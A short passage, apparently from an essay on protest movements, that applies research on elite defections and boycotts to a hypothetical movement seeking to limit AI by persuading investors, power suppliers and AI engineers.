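Early movements can also choose whom to persuade. Harvard Magazine reports that boycotts and strikes often weaken a regime more than huge demonstrations do. Recent research by Chenoweth and two colleagues found that a campaign aimed at wavering members of the elite can set off a chain of defections, even with few participants. For a movement that wanted to limit AI, these elites might include investors, electricity suppliers and engineers at AI companies. It could start with people like the developer Teslo met, who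 already dislikes the future he is helping to build.
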